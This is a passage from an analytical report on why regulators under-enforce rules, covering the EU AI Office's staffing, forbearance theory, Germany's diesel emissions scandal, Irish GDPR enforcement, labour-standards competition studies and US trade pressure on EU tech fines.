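The fines are also substantial, at least for large companies. The maximum is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €20 billion could face the €600 million fine in the invented example. A developer with a turnover below €500 million could be fined at most €15 million. If compliance would cost the developer more than that, paying the fine would be cheaper even if it were certain to be imposed, and the Commission would have to rely on its power to restrict the model or on the threat to the developer's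 reputation.

Staffing is the weaker part of the AI Office's enforcement capacity. In September 2025 the office had more than 125 employees and planned to recruit another 35 by the end of the year, according to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*. When enforcement began in August 2026, a Commission official put the total at about 145, according to *EU blir världens AI-polis* in the Swedish outlet Dagens PS. If the two counts cover the same jobs, the office was still short of its 2025 target.

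Only a fraction of these people supervise the most powerful models. Stan's figure for the evaluation unit was 36, the Croatian news site tportal's *Bruxelles povlači kočnicu najmoćnijim tvrtkama* gave 37, and the AI researcher Théophile Touzet told Dagens PS it was around 35. AP reported that the EU was adding 38 people to monitor AI companies. That may be the same unit, described as new because its powers were new.

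Touzet thought the work would probably need more than 150 people. Eight AI safety think tanks and dozens of experts asked the Commission in an open letter to reach 160 staff by 2030, according to the Czech site AI Founders' *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků* (2026). The think tanks want stronger oversight, so their figure is partly a negotiating position. AI Founders expected a team of 36 to enforce the rules selectively, and advised companies that the short-term risk was a complaint rather than a random audit.

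Hiring is difficult partly because of low pay. Transformer reported that recent job advertisements offered between $55,000 and $120,000, with low taxes, while technical staff at leading AI companies can easily earn more than a million dollars. The EU's rigid pay scales leave it little room to compete, whereas Britain's AI Security Institute can pay more than the usual civil service rates. The Commission also takes months to hire, accepts only EU citizens and is under pressure to balance nationalities. Some candidates accept other jobs while they wait.

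The office has nevertheless attracted specialists, including a researcher from Oxford, a former Google employee and a former member of the British institute. Senior posts took longer to fill. The unit for the most advanced models had no permanent head from mid-2024 to the end of 2025, so Lucilla Sioli, the director of the whole office, ran it as well. In January 2026 the Commission appointed Matthieu Delescluse, an experienced EU official with a doctorate in neuroscience but no direct experience in AI safety, according to tportal. Applications for lead scientific adviser closed in December 2024. By August 2026 Alessandro Abate, a computer scientist at Oxford, had the job, and a panel of 60 independent experts was supporting the office and the national authorities, according to the technology site Verdict.

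Delescluse answered doubts about his unit's strength at an event in London in early 2026, before the unit had enforcement powers. He said the Commission had ways to make companies use the most advanced methods for evaluating models and their risks. He also said his unit was already talking to most providers of the leading models and could move on to formal requests for information if necessary. The 60 experts on the advisory panel may ease the shortage of expertise, but they can't replace officials who follow a case from day to day.

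A small team also cannot pursue every risk. Laura Lazaro Cabrera of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights group, told Dagens PS that the Commission should not spend all its enforcement resources on cybersecurity and loss of control. She thought the office should not choose which risks to pursue based on headlines about dramatic incidents.

### Member states without an authority

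In November 2026, sixteen governments were still late in naming a supervisor under the AI Act. Sergey Lagodinsky, a German Green member of the European Parliament, wrote to the Commission asking it to open formal proceedings against them. According to Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος, citing Politico, he told governments to stop blaming the EU for falling behind in AI while they missed their own deadlines.

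Denmark shows how a country can miss such a deadline without anyone opposing the law. The government's bill to set up supervision lapsed when the country held an election in March 2026. The transparency rules took effect in August, and the ministry said it expected to reintroduce the bill in the next parliamentary year. The chair of Denmark's data ethics council complained that a citizen who found an unlabelled deepfake had no real way to report it. A business federation was also unhappy, because companies cannot postpone compliance until the next parliamentary year, as the newspaper B.T. reported in *EU-regler for kunstig intelligens gælder men dansk klagevej mangler* (2026).

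Hungary looks more like a case of unwillingness. It has not designated an authority, and it passed a law allowing the police to use facial recognition at Pride events, a use that legal experts say the AI Act prohibits. Biometric Update's *Digital rights groups urge EU to implement AI Act according to schedule* reports that a coalition of 31 digital rights groups raised the Hungarian law in September 2025 and argued that the Commission's lack of response had encouraged other governments to hesitate. That month, Yvo Volman, a Commission director, responded to calls for a pause by telling members of the European Parliament that "there is not going to be an overall moratorium". The EU later postponed the high-risk rules but did not suspend the whole act.

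Ordinary administrative slowness may explain much of the delay among the other late governments. In October 2026 the EU extended the deadline for bids to build seven large AI computing centres because national governments needed more time to complete their procedures, though they had good reason to want a share of the €30 billion programme. If governments are late even when money is on offer, their delay in naming a supervisor is weak evidence that they oppose the AI Act.

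### The record since August 2026

The AI Office began formal enforcement with requests for information in August 2026. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI providers in the EU, dates them to 24 August in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, five days earlier than Mondaq does. He describes the office's approach before August as very cooperative. The letters were titled "Simple request for information", but he thought they were less simple than that. The office now expected companies to have their documents ready, to have appointed a representative, and either to have signed the EU's code of practice for AI models or to be able to show compliance another way. Providers of the riskiest models received extra questions.

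According to Mondaq, each request to a model provider must state its legal basis, purpose and deadline, and warn of fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading information. The warning gives the office some protection against careless answers, but its staff still need to know enough to recognise misleading ones.

In January 2026 the Commission had already opened a formal investigation into X under another law, the Digital Services Act, which covers online platforms, after manipulated sexual images made with the chatbot Grok appeared there, Help Net Security reported. The AI Act gives the Commission more direct control over AI models, but Washington's hostility to EU rules on American technology companies may make it cautious about using that control.

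By early December, the known steps under the AI Act's rules for models were these requests and the Commission's questions to Anthropic and OpenAI about safety incidents. Four months is too soon to expect a fine, so the lack of one is weak evidence about the Commission's willingness to enforce the rules. Its capacity will be tested more if a developer's answers are inadequate, because the office would then have to evaluate the model itself, and it has had trouble hiring the specialists needed to do that.

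## Economic dependence: governments that need the firms they regulate

A regulator with the staff, expertise and legal powers to enforce a rule may still hold back because its government relies on the jobs, tax revenue or investment that the offending firms provide.

Suppose a factory employs a third of a town's workers and dumps waste into the river. In a case of economic dependence, an honest, competent inspector finds the waste, but the minister asks her to wait because closing the factory would put so many people out of work. This differs from corruption, where the owner pays the inspector to report clean water, and from low capacity, where an agency with two inspectors for the whole province may never visit. It also differs from what economists call regulatory capture, where the agency serves the industry it oversees because its inspectors hope for jobs at the factory and have come to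 see the rules as its managers do.

Economic dependence, corruption and understaffing can all leave a factory unfined, but the pattern of leniency should differ. If dependence is the cause, leniency should increase with a firm's importance to the economy, so the same agency should be stricter with a small firm, or with a foreign one whose workers live elsewhere, than with a big local employer. A corrupt official would favour whoever pays, and an understaffed agency would neglect large and small firms alike.

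### Choosing not to enforce

Forbearance does not require dependence on a firm, and much of the research on it concerns poor people. Holland's *Voting for Forbearance* (2015) defines it as "intentional and revocable government leniency toward violations of the law". The government must be able to punish the offence, choose not to, and remain free to change its mind. In 2012, for example, President Obama suspended the deportation of young undocumented immigrants, although the authorities had the budget and agents to deport them and the law required it. A later president could reverse the decision. An amnesty or a repeal is different because the state gives up its right to punish.

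Holland's *The Distributive Politics of Enforcement* tests the idea on street vendors, whom Latin American cities often tolerate despite laws banning or restricting them. It compares police operations against unlicensed vendors in 89 districts of Lima, Santiago and Bogotá. Each district in Lima and Santiago elects its own mayor, while Bogotá elects one mayor for the whole city, who appoints the district administrators.

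With budgets and other factors held constant, poor districts carried out 78% fewer enforcement operations per vendor than better-off ones in Lima and 73% fewer in Santiago. In Bogotá, a district's poverty made no difference. If poverty itself made enforcement harder, it should have done so there too, so local mayors were more likely protecting their votes. Enforcement in Bogotá instead varied over time, and mayors who drew their support from better-off voters ran almost five times as many operations as mayors who represented the poor. The police budget rose while operations fell, according to Good Authority's *Why all the illegal street vending*, so a shortage of money is an unlikely cause.

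Tolerance also gave each vendor in Lima free use of the pavement, which Holland estimated was worth about $1,560 a year, compared with the $115 that one of the city's largest social programmes gave each poor family.

Her electoral argument does not transfer easily to large companies. She expects voters of all incomes to reject leniency toward offences that mainly benefit the rich, and the usual assumption is that rich offenders get leniency through bribes, lobbying or connections. A large employer may be an exception, because its workers and suppliers vote and may want the government to treat it leniently.

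Holland also points out that a government can avoid enforcing a law by denying an agency resources, so low capacity may itself be a choice. This difficulty affects every case in this section. *Forbearance* (Holland 2016) proposes ways to distinguish politicians who are unable to enforce a law from those who are unwilling.

### Why pass a law and then ignore it?

A politician might tolerate offences under an old law to win votes, but it is harder to explain why a government would pass a new law that it doesn't intend to enforce fully. Basu, Chau and Kanbur (2005) offer an explanation for minimum wage laws in *Turning a Blind Eye*.

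The model has a single local employer, who holds wages down by hiring fewer people than a competitive market would. A well-chosen minimum wage can therefore raise both pay and employment. The government first announces the minimum wage. The employer then guesses how likely an inspection is and decides how many people to hire and what to pay them. Finally, the government chooses how often to inspect. An employer caught underpaying has to make up the difference but pays no fine.

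A government that could commit in advance to a rate of inspection would set a minimum wage that the employer paid in full. Without that commitment, the government would prefer to cancel inspections once everyone is receiving the minimum, because they cost money and find nothing. The employer expects this and pays less.

A government that cannot bind itself inspects up to the point where a little more inspection costs as much as it is worth:

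*c* / (1 − *λ*)² = *γ* × *s*^*α*

Here *λ* is the chance of an inspection, *c* reflects the cost of inspection, and *γ* is how much the government cares about low pay and unemployment relative to efficiency. *s* is the underpayment as a share of the minimum wage, and a higher *α* makes small underpayments matter less compared with large ones. The table shows the government's choice for some invented values, with *γ* and *α* both set to 1.

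| Underpayment, as a share of the minimum wage | Chance of inspection if *c* is 0.04 | Chance of inspection if *c* is 0.16 |
|---|---|---|
| 4% | 0% | 0% |
| 16% | 50% | 0% |
| 25% | 60% | 20% |

The government will send inspectors only if there is underpayment to find, so it sets the minimum wage higher than the wage it expects employers to pay. Employers know that this gap gives it a reason to inspect, so the law has some effect even though they routinely break it. A government that cares only about efficiency (*γ* = 0) never inspects, so employers ignore its minimum wage and the labour market stays inefficient.

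Basu and colleagues count only the cost of inspecting. They suggest that the model could apply to other rules, such as consumer standards, and it could naturally be extended by adding the jobs or tax revenue that enforcement puts at risk to the cost. In the table, raising *c* from 0.04 to 0.16 ends inspections where workers are 16% underpaid. The extension is rough, because a government risks losing a firm mainly when it punishes a breach, and the model doesn't treat punishment as a separate decision.

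Higher fines would not necessarily help. When Basu and colleagues add a fine to the model, some employers comply, but those who still break the law hire fewer people and pay them less. If employers expect no inspections, no fine has any effect.

### What the dependence argument requires

Economic dependence can weaken enforcement only if the firm matters to the economy and can harm it by leaving, cutting jobs, or withholding investment or a service. The officials who decide whether to enforce must also suffer from that harm, either directly or through a minister who controls their budget and careers. When all these conditions hold, officials will probably be gentler with that firm than with one the country could do without.

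The argument can fail for several reasons. A mine cannot move, and a carmaker would find it expensive to leave its home factories. The firm and the government may depend on each other equally. A regulator with a secure budget and legal independence may not care what the finance minister loses. Germany and Ireland are useful tests because both are rich countries with professional civil services, so a general lack of state capacity is a less plausible explanation for weak enforcement there than in Gujarat.

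### Germany and diesel emissions

EU rules ban defeat devices, which are features that sense conditions such as temperature or speed and weaken a car's emission controls in normal driving. The ban has exceptions, including one for protecting the engine. The rules also limit nitrogen oxide emissions, and since 2014 the limit for new diesel models has been 80 milligrams per kilometre.

In the EU, a national authority approves each new car model, and the approval is valid in every member state. According to the European Parliament's *Report on the inquiry into emission measurements in the automotive sector* (2017), testing before the scandal often took place in the manufacturer's own laboratory, supervised by a technical service that the manufacturer usually chose. Both the technical services and the authorities got part of their income from carmakers' fees. In the United States, by contrast,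 the fees go to the Treasury, and Congress decides how much the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) receives.

European authorities had known since at least 2004–2005 that diesel cars emitted far more on the road than in the laboratory, and they generally blamed an unrealistic test. In April 2012, however, the European Commission's research centre reported a car that met the limits only between 20 and 30 °C, and a Commission official replied that this was "a clear case of 'hard' cycle beating". The department's senior managers later told the inquiry that nobody had informed them. In Germany, some people in the environment ministry suspected as early as 2007–08 that manufacturers could manipulate emission controls, according to Clean Energy Wire's *Environment ministry did not know about illegal defeat devices* (2016), but the ministry's representatives denied knowing about illegal devices.

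The discovery came from the United States. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research organisation, tested Volkswagen's diesel cars, and the company sent its chief executive a memo about the tests in May 2014, according to Cars.com's *VW*. American regulators then asked Volkswagen to justify how its emission controls worked. Fortune's *Volkswagen Former CEO Told of Defeat Device Admission* (2016) reports that the company admitted to California's regulator on 3 September 2015 that it had used defeat devices. On 18 September the EPA publicly accused Volkswagen of installing software that recognised the test, and said the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted level of nitrogen oxides in normal driving.

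The European Parliament's inquiry concluded that no authority in the EU had searched for defeat devices before then, and that member states had broken their legal duty to enforce the ban on them. At least Germany, France, Italy and Luxembourg had evidence that manufacturers were designing emission controls around the test. By early 2017 no member state had penalised a carmaker under the emissions regulation or withdrawn an approval. The inquiry blamed delays in introducing a road test partly on lobbying and the wish to spare the industry after the 2008 financial crisis. It also found that the Commission "lacked the political will" to act on high emissions.

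Germany clearly depended on its carmakers, which employed hundreds of thousands of people, and the state of Lower Saxony held a fifth of the voting rights in Volkswagen. It is less clear how much the threat of carmakers leaving mattered. A carmaker could avoid a strict authority without moving a factory by seeking approval in another country, and the inquiry found that differing interpretations of the rules could make national authorities compete for business. But a country loses little beyond the fees when an approval moves abroad, and many carmakers chose an authority for reasons of geography or history.

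There is some evidence that pressure reached the officials. The German regulator, the Federal Motor Transport Authority (KBA), is part of the transport ministry. According to Clean Energy Wire, the newspaper Bild reported that a draft KBA report from 2016 had identified a defeat device in a Porsche model, and that the final version called it a "modification of the emissions performance" after the company intervened. The ministry replied that such exchanges on technical questions were standard and necessary. Manufacturers need to be able to correct factual mistakes, so the change in wording at most suggests pressure.

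The KBA's treatment of Volkswagen after the scandal is stronger evidence of leniency. In 2016 it approved modified software for cars with the engine at the centre of the scandal. The environmental group Deutsche Umwelthilfe sued because the new software still reduced exhaust cleaning outside a certain temperature range. A court ruled against the KBA in 2023, and both the KBA and Volkswagen appealed, according to dpa-AFX's *Klage gegen Abschalteinrichtungen bei Diesel-Autos* (2025). In January 2024 the same court found the approvals for 62 older models unlawful, according to electrive's *Diesel scandal* (2024). The appeal court upheld the ruling in the Golf Plus case in September 2025, but AFP's *Volkswagen to take Dieselgate case to U.S. federal court* (2025) reports that Volkswagen called the decision "not final" and planned a further appeal. The KBA's appeal is weaker evidence of leniency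 than its approvals, because agencies often defend their own decisions in court, whoever benefits.

Lack of capacity explains part of the failure. Before 2016, carmakers did not have to disclose their emission strategies, and proving without their help that software contained a defeat device required long and uncertain reverse engineering. KBA representatives also told the inquiry that the rules were too vague to apply, according to Greens/EFA's *German type approval authority Kraftfahrtbundesamt leaves many questions open*, an account by a party group critical of the agency. Yet no government or carmaker had asked the Commission to clarify the ban before the scandal. Authorities could also have varied the test conditions, which was much easier than analysing software. The law had always allowed extra tests, and Germany, France, Britain, Italy, Spain, Sweden and the Netherlands all carried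 them out after September 2015. The main change by then was greater suspicion and public pressure.

Dependence does not fully explain the failure, because countries without a large car industry searched for defeat devices no more than Germany did. The causes common to all these countries were probably the narrow official test and a system in which only the authority that had approved a car could effectively withdraw that approval.

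The best evidence for dependence is how authorities treated each other's manufacturers. Germany's KBA accused Fiat Chrysler of using a prohibited device in certain cars. The Italian authorities that had approved the cars disagreed, and the dispute went to mediation. Both countries' agencies worked under the same rules, but only the one outside the company's home country found a breach. A single case could also reflect an honest technical disagreement or an unusually suspicious car. To tell whether dependence or a difference in capacity explains the disagreement, a researcher would need both agencies to assess the same set of German, Italian and other cars without knowing who made them.

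Governments also protected the industry by openly weakening the rule. The new road test for approving cars initially allowed 2.1 times the legal limit, or 168 milligrams per kilometre. The inquiry found that eleven governments had strongly opposed a stricter proposal from the Commission. They included France, Italy, Spain, Slovakia and the Czech Republic, which all have important car factories, but not Germany. Weakening the rule changed what carmakers had to do, so it falls outside the definition of forbearance, but it may have served the same purpose.

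### Ireland and data protection

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, has applied since May 2018. The authority in the country where a company has its main EU establishment leads most cross-border cases against that company. Meta, Google, Apple, Microsoft and TikTok all run their EU operations from Ireland, so the Irish Data Protection Commission supervises them on behalf of several hundred million people elsewhere.

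Ireland relies heavily on such companies. In recent years, ten companies have paid more than half of its corporation tax. In 2016 the European Commission ordered Ireland to collect up to €13 billion in unpaid tax from Apple, and Ireland fought the order alongside Apple until both lost at the EU's highest court in 2024. Ireland had reasons to refuse the money, since it presents itself to investors as a stable place for business. The case shows that ministers were willing to give up tax revenue and side with a company, but the data regulator is legally independent of them.

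Critics complained that the regulator was slow. The Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a rights group, calculated in 2021 that 98% of the 164 major cases referred to Ireland were unresolved, a figure the regulator disputed. In May of that year, the European Parliament had asked the Commission to open proceedings against Ireland for failing to enforce the law properly.

Large fines followed, including €225 million for WhatsApp in 2021, €405 million for Instagram in 2022, €1.2 billion for Meta in 2023 and €530 million for TikTok in 2025. The regulator says in its defence that investigations of this size are complex, companies have a right to answer the case against them, and a rushed decision would collapse in court. Companies have appealed against many of the largest fines, and Ireland has collected only a small part of the total, so companies deciding whether to comply may expect to pay much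 less than the announced amounts.

Other national authorities pushed some of these fines up. In the WhatsApp case, the Irish regulator proposed a fine of €30 million to €50 million, and the European Data Protection Board, which brings the national authorities together, told it to reconsider. In the Meta case of 2023, the Irish draft contained no fine, and the board required one. Everyone had the same facts in each case, so the difference came from judgement rather than a lack of investigators. But that judgement may have been legal rather than economic. The Irish regulator argued that an order to suspend Meta's data transfers to the United States was sufficient, and such an order could hurt Meta more than a fine.

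The regulator's annual budget also grew, from about €2 million in 2014 to more than €20 million in 2022, and the big decisions came late in that expansion. This fits the view that it had lacked resources rather than will. But Holland's warning applies, because the government that depended on the companies also set the budget.

Amazon has its European headquarters in Luxembourg and is one of the largest employers in that very small country, yet in 2021 the national data regulator fined the company €746 million, then the largest fine under the GDPR. This is evidence against the claim that dependence reliably weakens enforcement. A fairer test of whether it does so in Ireland would compare the Irish regulator's draft penalties with those that other authorities propose for similar breaches, and check whether the difference grows with the company's importance to the Irish economy.

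### Governments and AI developers

Governments want investment from AI developers, and some already buy from them. In January 2025 OpenAI and its partners announced at the White House that they intended to spend $500 billion on American data centres over four years. In July 2025 the US Department of Defense awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. The same month, the British government signed an agreement with OpenAI to explore the use of its models in public services and investment in infrastructure. Britain's AI Security Institute also relies on companies to give it access to the models it tests.

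It is uncertain how much leverage this gives a single company. A defence ministry with four suppliers can replace one of them more easily than Germany could replace Volkswagen, and it can set conditions in its contracts. Dependence on the industry as a whole is harder to escape. Companies can also gain leverage before they build anything, by announcing investments they could later withhold.

The most direct evidence that enthusiasm for AI has softened enforcement comes from the FTC, the American consumer-protection agency. In July 2025 the White House's AI Action Plan called for a review of the agency's earlier investigations and orders to ensure that they did not unduly burden AI innovation. That December the FTC cancelled a 2024 order against Rytr, a small company whose AI writing tool could generate customer reviews. The government did not need Rytr for jobs, tax or defence, so the case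 points to a policy of sparing the industry rather than dependence on the firm. But the change of party alone might explain the reversal, since the FTC's two Republican commissioners had opposed the original case in 2024 and their party controlled the agency when it cancelled the order.

Most of the other retreats on AI have been changes to the rules. President Trump revoked the order that would have required developers to share safety test results, and the EU postponed its duties for high-risk systems. Neither is forbearance under Holland's definition, because a government cannot decline to enforce a duty it has removed or one that has not yet begun. Evidence of forbearance would have to come from rules in force, such as the EU's duties for general-purpose models. If the AI Office pursued small developers for missing documents but accepted inadequate answers from companies planning large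 data centres in Europe, dependence would be a plausible explanation, but so would the larger companies' better lawyers.

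## Trade incentives: competition, foreign pressure and access to markets

A government that doesn't depend on any one large employer may still leave a rule unenforced to protect its trade. For example, a country might export T-shirts and have a law protecting trade unions. If its neighbour stops punishing factories that sack union organisers, the government may do the same so that foreign buyers don't move their orders. If it fines a company from a powerful trading partner, the partner may threaten a tariff on T-shirts. And if foreign buyers insist on stronger union rights, the government may pass a new law to satisfy them but never send inspectors to enforce it.

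Regulatory competition occurs when governments adjust their rules or enforcement to attract investment or protect exports in response to other governments, as when one copies its neighbour. Mock compliance occurs when a government formally adopts an international standard but leaves practice largely unchanged, as when it passes a law for show. A tariff threat differs from both because it leads a country to weaken enforcement to please another government rather than investors or customers.

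### Competition for investment

Critics of globalisation often describe regulatory competition as a "race to the bottom", in which each government weakens its standards because the others have. Much of their case rests on examples such as the Rana Plaza garment factory in Bangladesh, which collapsed in 2013 and killed 1,136 workers. Im and McLaren (2023), in *Global Value Chains and Labor Standards*, cite commentators who blamed the disaster on competition for Western contracts, and a press report that buyers moved orders to Vietnam, Indonesia and Cambodia after Bangladesh tightened its enforcement of safety rules.

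The best-known worldwide test of the idea is Davies and Vadlamannati's *A race to the bottom in labor standards* (2013). They studied 135 countries over 17 years and found that when labour standards fell in other countries, a country's own standards tended to fall too. The link was stronger for labour practice than for labour law, and strongest among developing countries with weak standards.

An earlier version, *A Race to the Bottom in Labour Standards* (2011), covers 148 developing countries from 1985 to 2002 and explains the method. It uses an index of union rights, such as the rights to organise, bargain and strike, with one part for the law and another for recorded violations. The two parts are only weakly correlated (0.20), so a country's laws are a poor guide to how it treats unions. The index doesn't cover wages or working hours.

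To see whether governments respond to one another, the researchers used spatial estimation. Despite its name, the method need not involve distance. It asks whether a country's score moves with a weighted average of everyone else's:

*L* = *a* + *ρ* × (*w*₁*L*₁ + *w*₂*L*₂ + …) + controls + error

Here *L* is the country's own score, *a* is a constant for that country, and *L*₁, *L*₂ and so on are the other countries' scores. Each weight *w* is a country's share of the others' combined economic output, on the assumption that governments pay more attention to larger economies. The controls include the country's own score in the previous year, its income and its level of democracy. The key number is *ρ*, which is zero if governments ignore each other and positive if they move together.

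Suppose a country has three rivals with economies of $600 billion, $300 billion and $100 billion and scores of 20, 30 and 40. The average of their scores, weighted by the size of their economies, is 25. If the largest rival's score drops by 5 points, the average drops by 3. Davies and Vadlamannati's main estimate of *ρ* in the 2011 version was 0.41, which implies that the country would lower its own score by about 1.2 points.

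A correlation of this kind doesn't show which country is responding to the other, or whether both are. The researchers therefore predicted the rivals' scores from the rivals' own circumstances, such as their economic growth and politics. They assumed that these circumstances affect labour standards at home only through the rivals' standards. That assumption could fail, because a boom in a large neighbouring economy may directly change working life at home.

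The table shows how much a country's score would fall, relative to the average, if the weighted average of its rivals' scores fell by one standard deviation (a typical amount of variation).

| Countries | Union rights overall | Practice | Law |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 3.8% | 3.0% | No clear effect |
| With below-median standards | 5.1% | 4.3% | No clear effect |
| With above-median standards | No clear effect | 0.8% | No clear effect |

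Two other ways of weighting the rivals did show an effect on the law, though a smaller one than on practice. Davies and Vadlamannati suggest that governments keep labour-friendly laws to look respectable and compete for investors by ignoring violations. But they add that some governments may be unable to enforce the laws, and their figures can't distinguish between the two explanations.

The finding has other weak points. A race to the top would also produce a positive *ρ*, and the researchers concluded that the race was downward because average scores fell during the period. They allowed for a steady worldwide trend but not for changes particular to each year. If human rights monitors became more thorough in some years, recorded violations would rise in many countries at once, which could look like governments copying each other. When the researchers did allow for each year separately, *ρ*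 became strongly negative. They argue that this is an artefact, because a country is not counted among its own rivals, so in any one year the average among a high-standard country's rivals is slightly lower than the average among a low-standard country's rivals. Their better defence is that the downward trend was similar in countries with strong and weak standards, while the apparent competition differed between them.

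### Competition for exports

Guasti and Koenig-Archibugi (2022), in *Has Global Trade Competition Really Led to a Race to the Bottom*, found no evidence of such a race among export rivals. They used two datasets on union rights in practice, one covering 137 countries from 1985 to 2002 and the other 144 countries from 1994 to 2010. The first came from the same research project as Davies and Vadlamannati's index.

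Guasti and Koenig-Archibugi argued that earlier studies had identified rivals badly. Davies and Vadlamannati's main weights give equal importance to two countries with economies of the same size, even if one sells the same goods as the country in question and the other sells nothing similar. Another study had compared exports in only ten broad categories, one of which contains both wood products and steel. Guasti and Koenig-Archibugi used finer categories and gave more weight to competitors that export more. They also let exposure to competition vary by country, since South Korea, for example, faces far more competition in world markets than North Korea.

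They then looked only at countries whose competitors' practices had worsened, because countries in a race to the bottom would respond to such a decline. The estimated response was 0.004 in one dataset and −0.025 in the other. Both margins of uncertainty included zero and were several times wider than the estimates. These numbers aren't on the same scale as Davies and Vadlamannati's 0.41. Dozens of variations gave almost the same results. They also found no sign of a "regulatory chill", in which countries hold back improvements until their competitors improve.

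This does not refute the earlier result, because Guasti and Koenig-Archibugi studied rivals for export markets, while Davies and Vadlamannati studied rivals for foreign investment. Guasti and Koenig-Archibugi say competition for investment needs the same closer examination, which they haven't carried out. A government might watch where factories are moving but pay little attention to which countries export the same goods.

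Im and McLaren (2021), in *Foreign Direct Investment, Global Value Chains, and Labor Rights*, studied investment, but they asked whether a more open world economy makes governments weaken union rights. A positive *ρ* doesn't show whether this happens, because governments can copy each other closely and still all settle on strong standards.

In one model of competition for foreign investment, a government that strengthens union rights wins its workers a larger share of foreign firms' profits, but it also drives some firms to rival countries and discourages others from investing anywhere. Cheaper transport raises the value of all three effects in the same proportion, so it doesn't change the government's choice. With more host countries, each country's share of the gains shrinks, but a small increase in union rights can still drive away almost all of its investors. As the number of similar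 countries grows, union rights in the model therefore fall toward zero.

They found little evidence that globalisation strengthened or weakened union rights. There was a tentative sign that it strengthened them in countries whose rivals for investment were nearby and weakened them where the rivals were far away, but the effects were small. Im and McLaren published a later version of the paper under the same title in the *Journal of Development Economics* in 2026.

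Im and McLaren's companion paper, which is purely theoretical, covers working conditions such as safety. In its model, trade makes standards stricter than in a closed economy because richer workers want better conditions. Standards then weaken if the next country to join world trade closely resembles the ones already competing. There is some empirical evidence that similarity matters. After South Korea's minimum wage rose sharply in 2017 and 2018, Korean firms with foreign subsidiaries moved some production abroad, but only to subsidiaries in East Asia.

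Together, these studies make a worldwide race to the bottom look doubtful. Competition among similar countries with weak standards that want the same investors is still plausible, and it probably affects enforcement more than law. It may occur even without any actual loss of investment. Davies and Vadlamannati point out that politicians who believe investors prefer lax countries have the same reason to hold back, whether or not they are right.

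None of this research covers AI. Countries that want data centres may well compete as these studies describe, since a company can build in many similar places. But the EU's AI Act applies to models that companies sell in the EU, wherever they developed them. A developer can't escape it by moving its computers, so the EU has less reason to fear that enforcing those rules will drive away investment. It has more reason to worry about how a developer's home government will react.

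### American pressure over EU digital rules

When the United States objects to an EU fine on Google, it can threaten tariffs on European steel or cars. Enforcing the fine could then hurt industries unrelated to the case. A regulator that doesn't depend on Google may still come under pressure from colleagues trying to protect steelworkers.

The European Commission is especially exposed to trade pressure because it both negotiates the EU's trade deals and enforces its rules on large technology companies. Its trade and competition commissioners belong to the same decision-making body, whereas a national regulator such as Ireland's data protection authority has some legal separation from the ministers who deal with trade.

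The clearest case is a fine against Google that the European Commission delayed in September 2025. The Commission had concluded that Google abused its power in online advertising technology, and planned to announce the fine on 1 September. *Google's adtech fine pulled at last minute over EU-US trade tensions* (Crofts, Vasant and Hirst, 2025) reported that the Commission stopped the announcement a few hours beforehand, and that the trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, had opposed the fine and Washington had lobbied against it. Reuters' *Google adtech fine on hold as EU awaits lower US car duties* (2025) cited three people with knowledge of the matter, who said the Commission was waiting for the United States to cut tariffs on European cars, as it had promised in a trade deal that summer.

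The Commission then announced a fine of €2.95 billion on 5 September. According to the law firm Macfarlanes' *Google adtech case highlights growing politicisation of competition enforcement*, a Commission spokesperson declined to comment on the delay. Good reporting attributes the delay to trade, but it lasted four days, and no public evidence shows that the amount of the fine changed.

The harder decision was whether to break up Google's advertising business. The Commission had said that a break-up could resolve the central conflict of interest in the case, but first asked Google to propose its own solution. A year later, the Commission still hadn't decided, and Euractiv's *Un an après, l’UE bute à nouveau sur le démantèlement des activités* (2026) reported that a new American court ruling could influence the outcome. Trade may have slowed this decision as well, but competition authorities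 often take a long time over break-ups, and it is sensible to wait for a court ruling on the same business in another country.

American pressure increased in December 2025, when the Commission fined the social network X €120 million under the Digital Services Act. The US trade representative's office threatened to use "every tool at its disposal" if the EU continued what the office called discriminatory treatment of American companies. TechRadar's *EU gears up for even more tough tech enforcement in 2026* reports that the office named European companies that benefited from access to the American market, including Siemens, Spotify and the French AI developer Mistral. The United States also restricted travel by Thierry Breton, a former commissioner who had championed the rules. By February, President Emmanuel Macron of France was predicting American action over digital regulation, according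 to The Indian Express' *Europe worries about another Trump blowup, this one on tech* (2026).

Another proposal would have given Washington a more regular say in enforcement. In spring 2026, the German newspaper Handelsblatt reported that the Commission and the American government were considering a joint body to discuss how the EU applied its technology and competition rules to American companies. In return, the United States would lower tariffs on machinery, special vehicles, steel and aluminium. The Greek technology site InfoCom, summarising the report, noted that the plan would use the Commission's discretion in enforcement and leave the text of the rules unchanged. The Commission confirmed that it was setting up a dialogue on digital matters, but said its purpose was to clear up misunderstandings and that the rules were not open to negotiation.

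That denial does not rule out the outcome Handelsblatt described. A government can refuse to change a law and still agree to start fewer cases, take longer over them or accept weaker remedies. Outsiders would find it hard to notice, because investigations already take years. The case against X, for example, lasted almost two years.

In July 2026, however, the European Commission enforced the EU's digital rules despite American trade pressure. American legislators asked President Trump to open a trade investigation into those rules under Section 301, a law that allows tariffs against countries that treat American trade unfairly (Stanciuc, 2026, *US lawmakers press Trump to open trade probe into EU tech rules*). Two days later, with a temporary American tariff about to expire and Trump choosing its replacement, the Commission fined Google €890 million for favouring its own services in search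 results and restricting app developers (Euronews, 2026, *Brussels slaps €890m fine on Google despite looming new US tariffs*). Both practices break the Digital Markets Act, which limits how the largest platforms can use their power.

The fine was the largest yet under that act, but it came to only about 0.22% of the annual turnover of Google's parent company, Alphabet, according to Sofokleous10's *Το ευρωπαϊκό πρόστιμο 890 εκατ. ευρώ στη Google απειλεί με «θύελλα»* (2026). The law allows fines of up to 10% of turnover. Teresa Ribera, the competition commissioner, said that the EU would not avoid acting because a partner disliked its law, and officials noted that they had fined the Chinese company Alibaba the same week. The US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, nevertheless called the EU's actions a real risk to stable trade. TASR's *Greer* reports that Google had 60 days to comply or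 face further penalties.

| Date | What the Commission did | Evidence of a link to trade |
|---|---|---|
| 1 September 2025 | Stopped a planned sanction against Google | Unnamed sources told Reuters and Crofts and colleagues |
| 5 September 2025 | Fined Google €2.95 billion | None that the amount changed |
| By September 2026 | Had not decided whether to break up Google's advertising business | Inference only; a US court case is another explanation |
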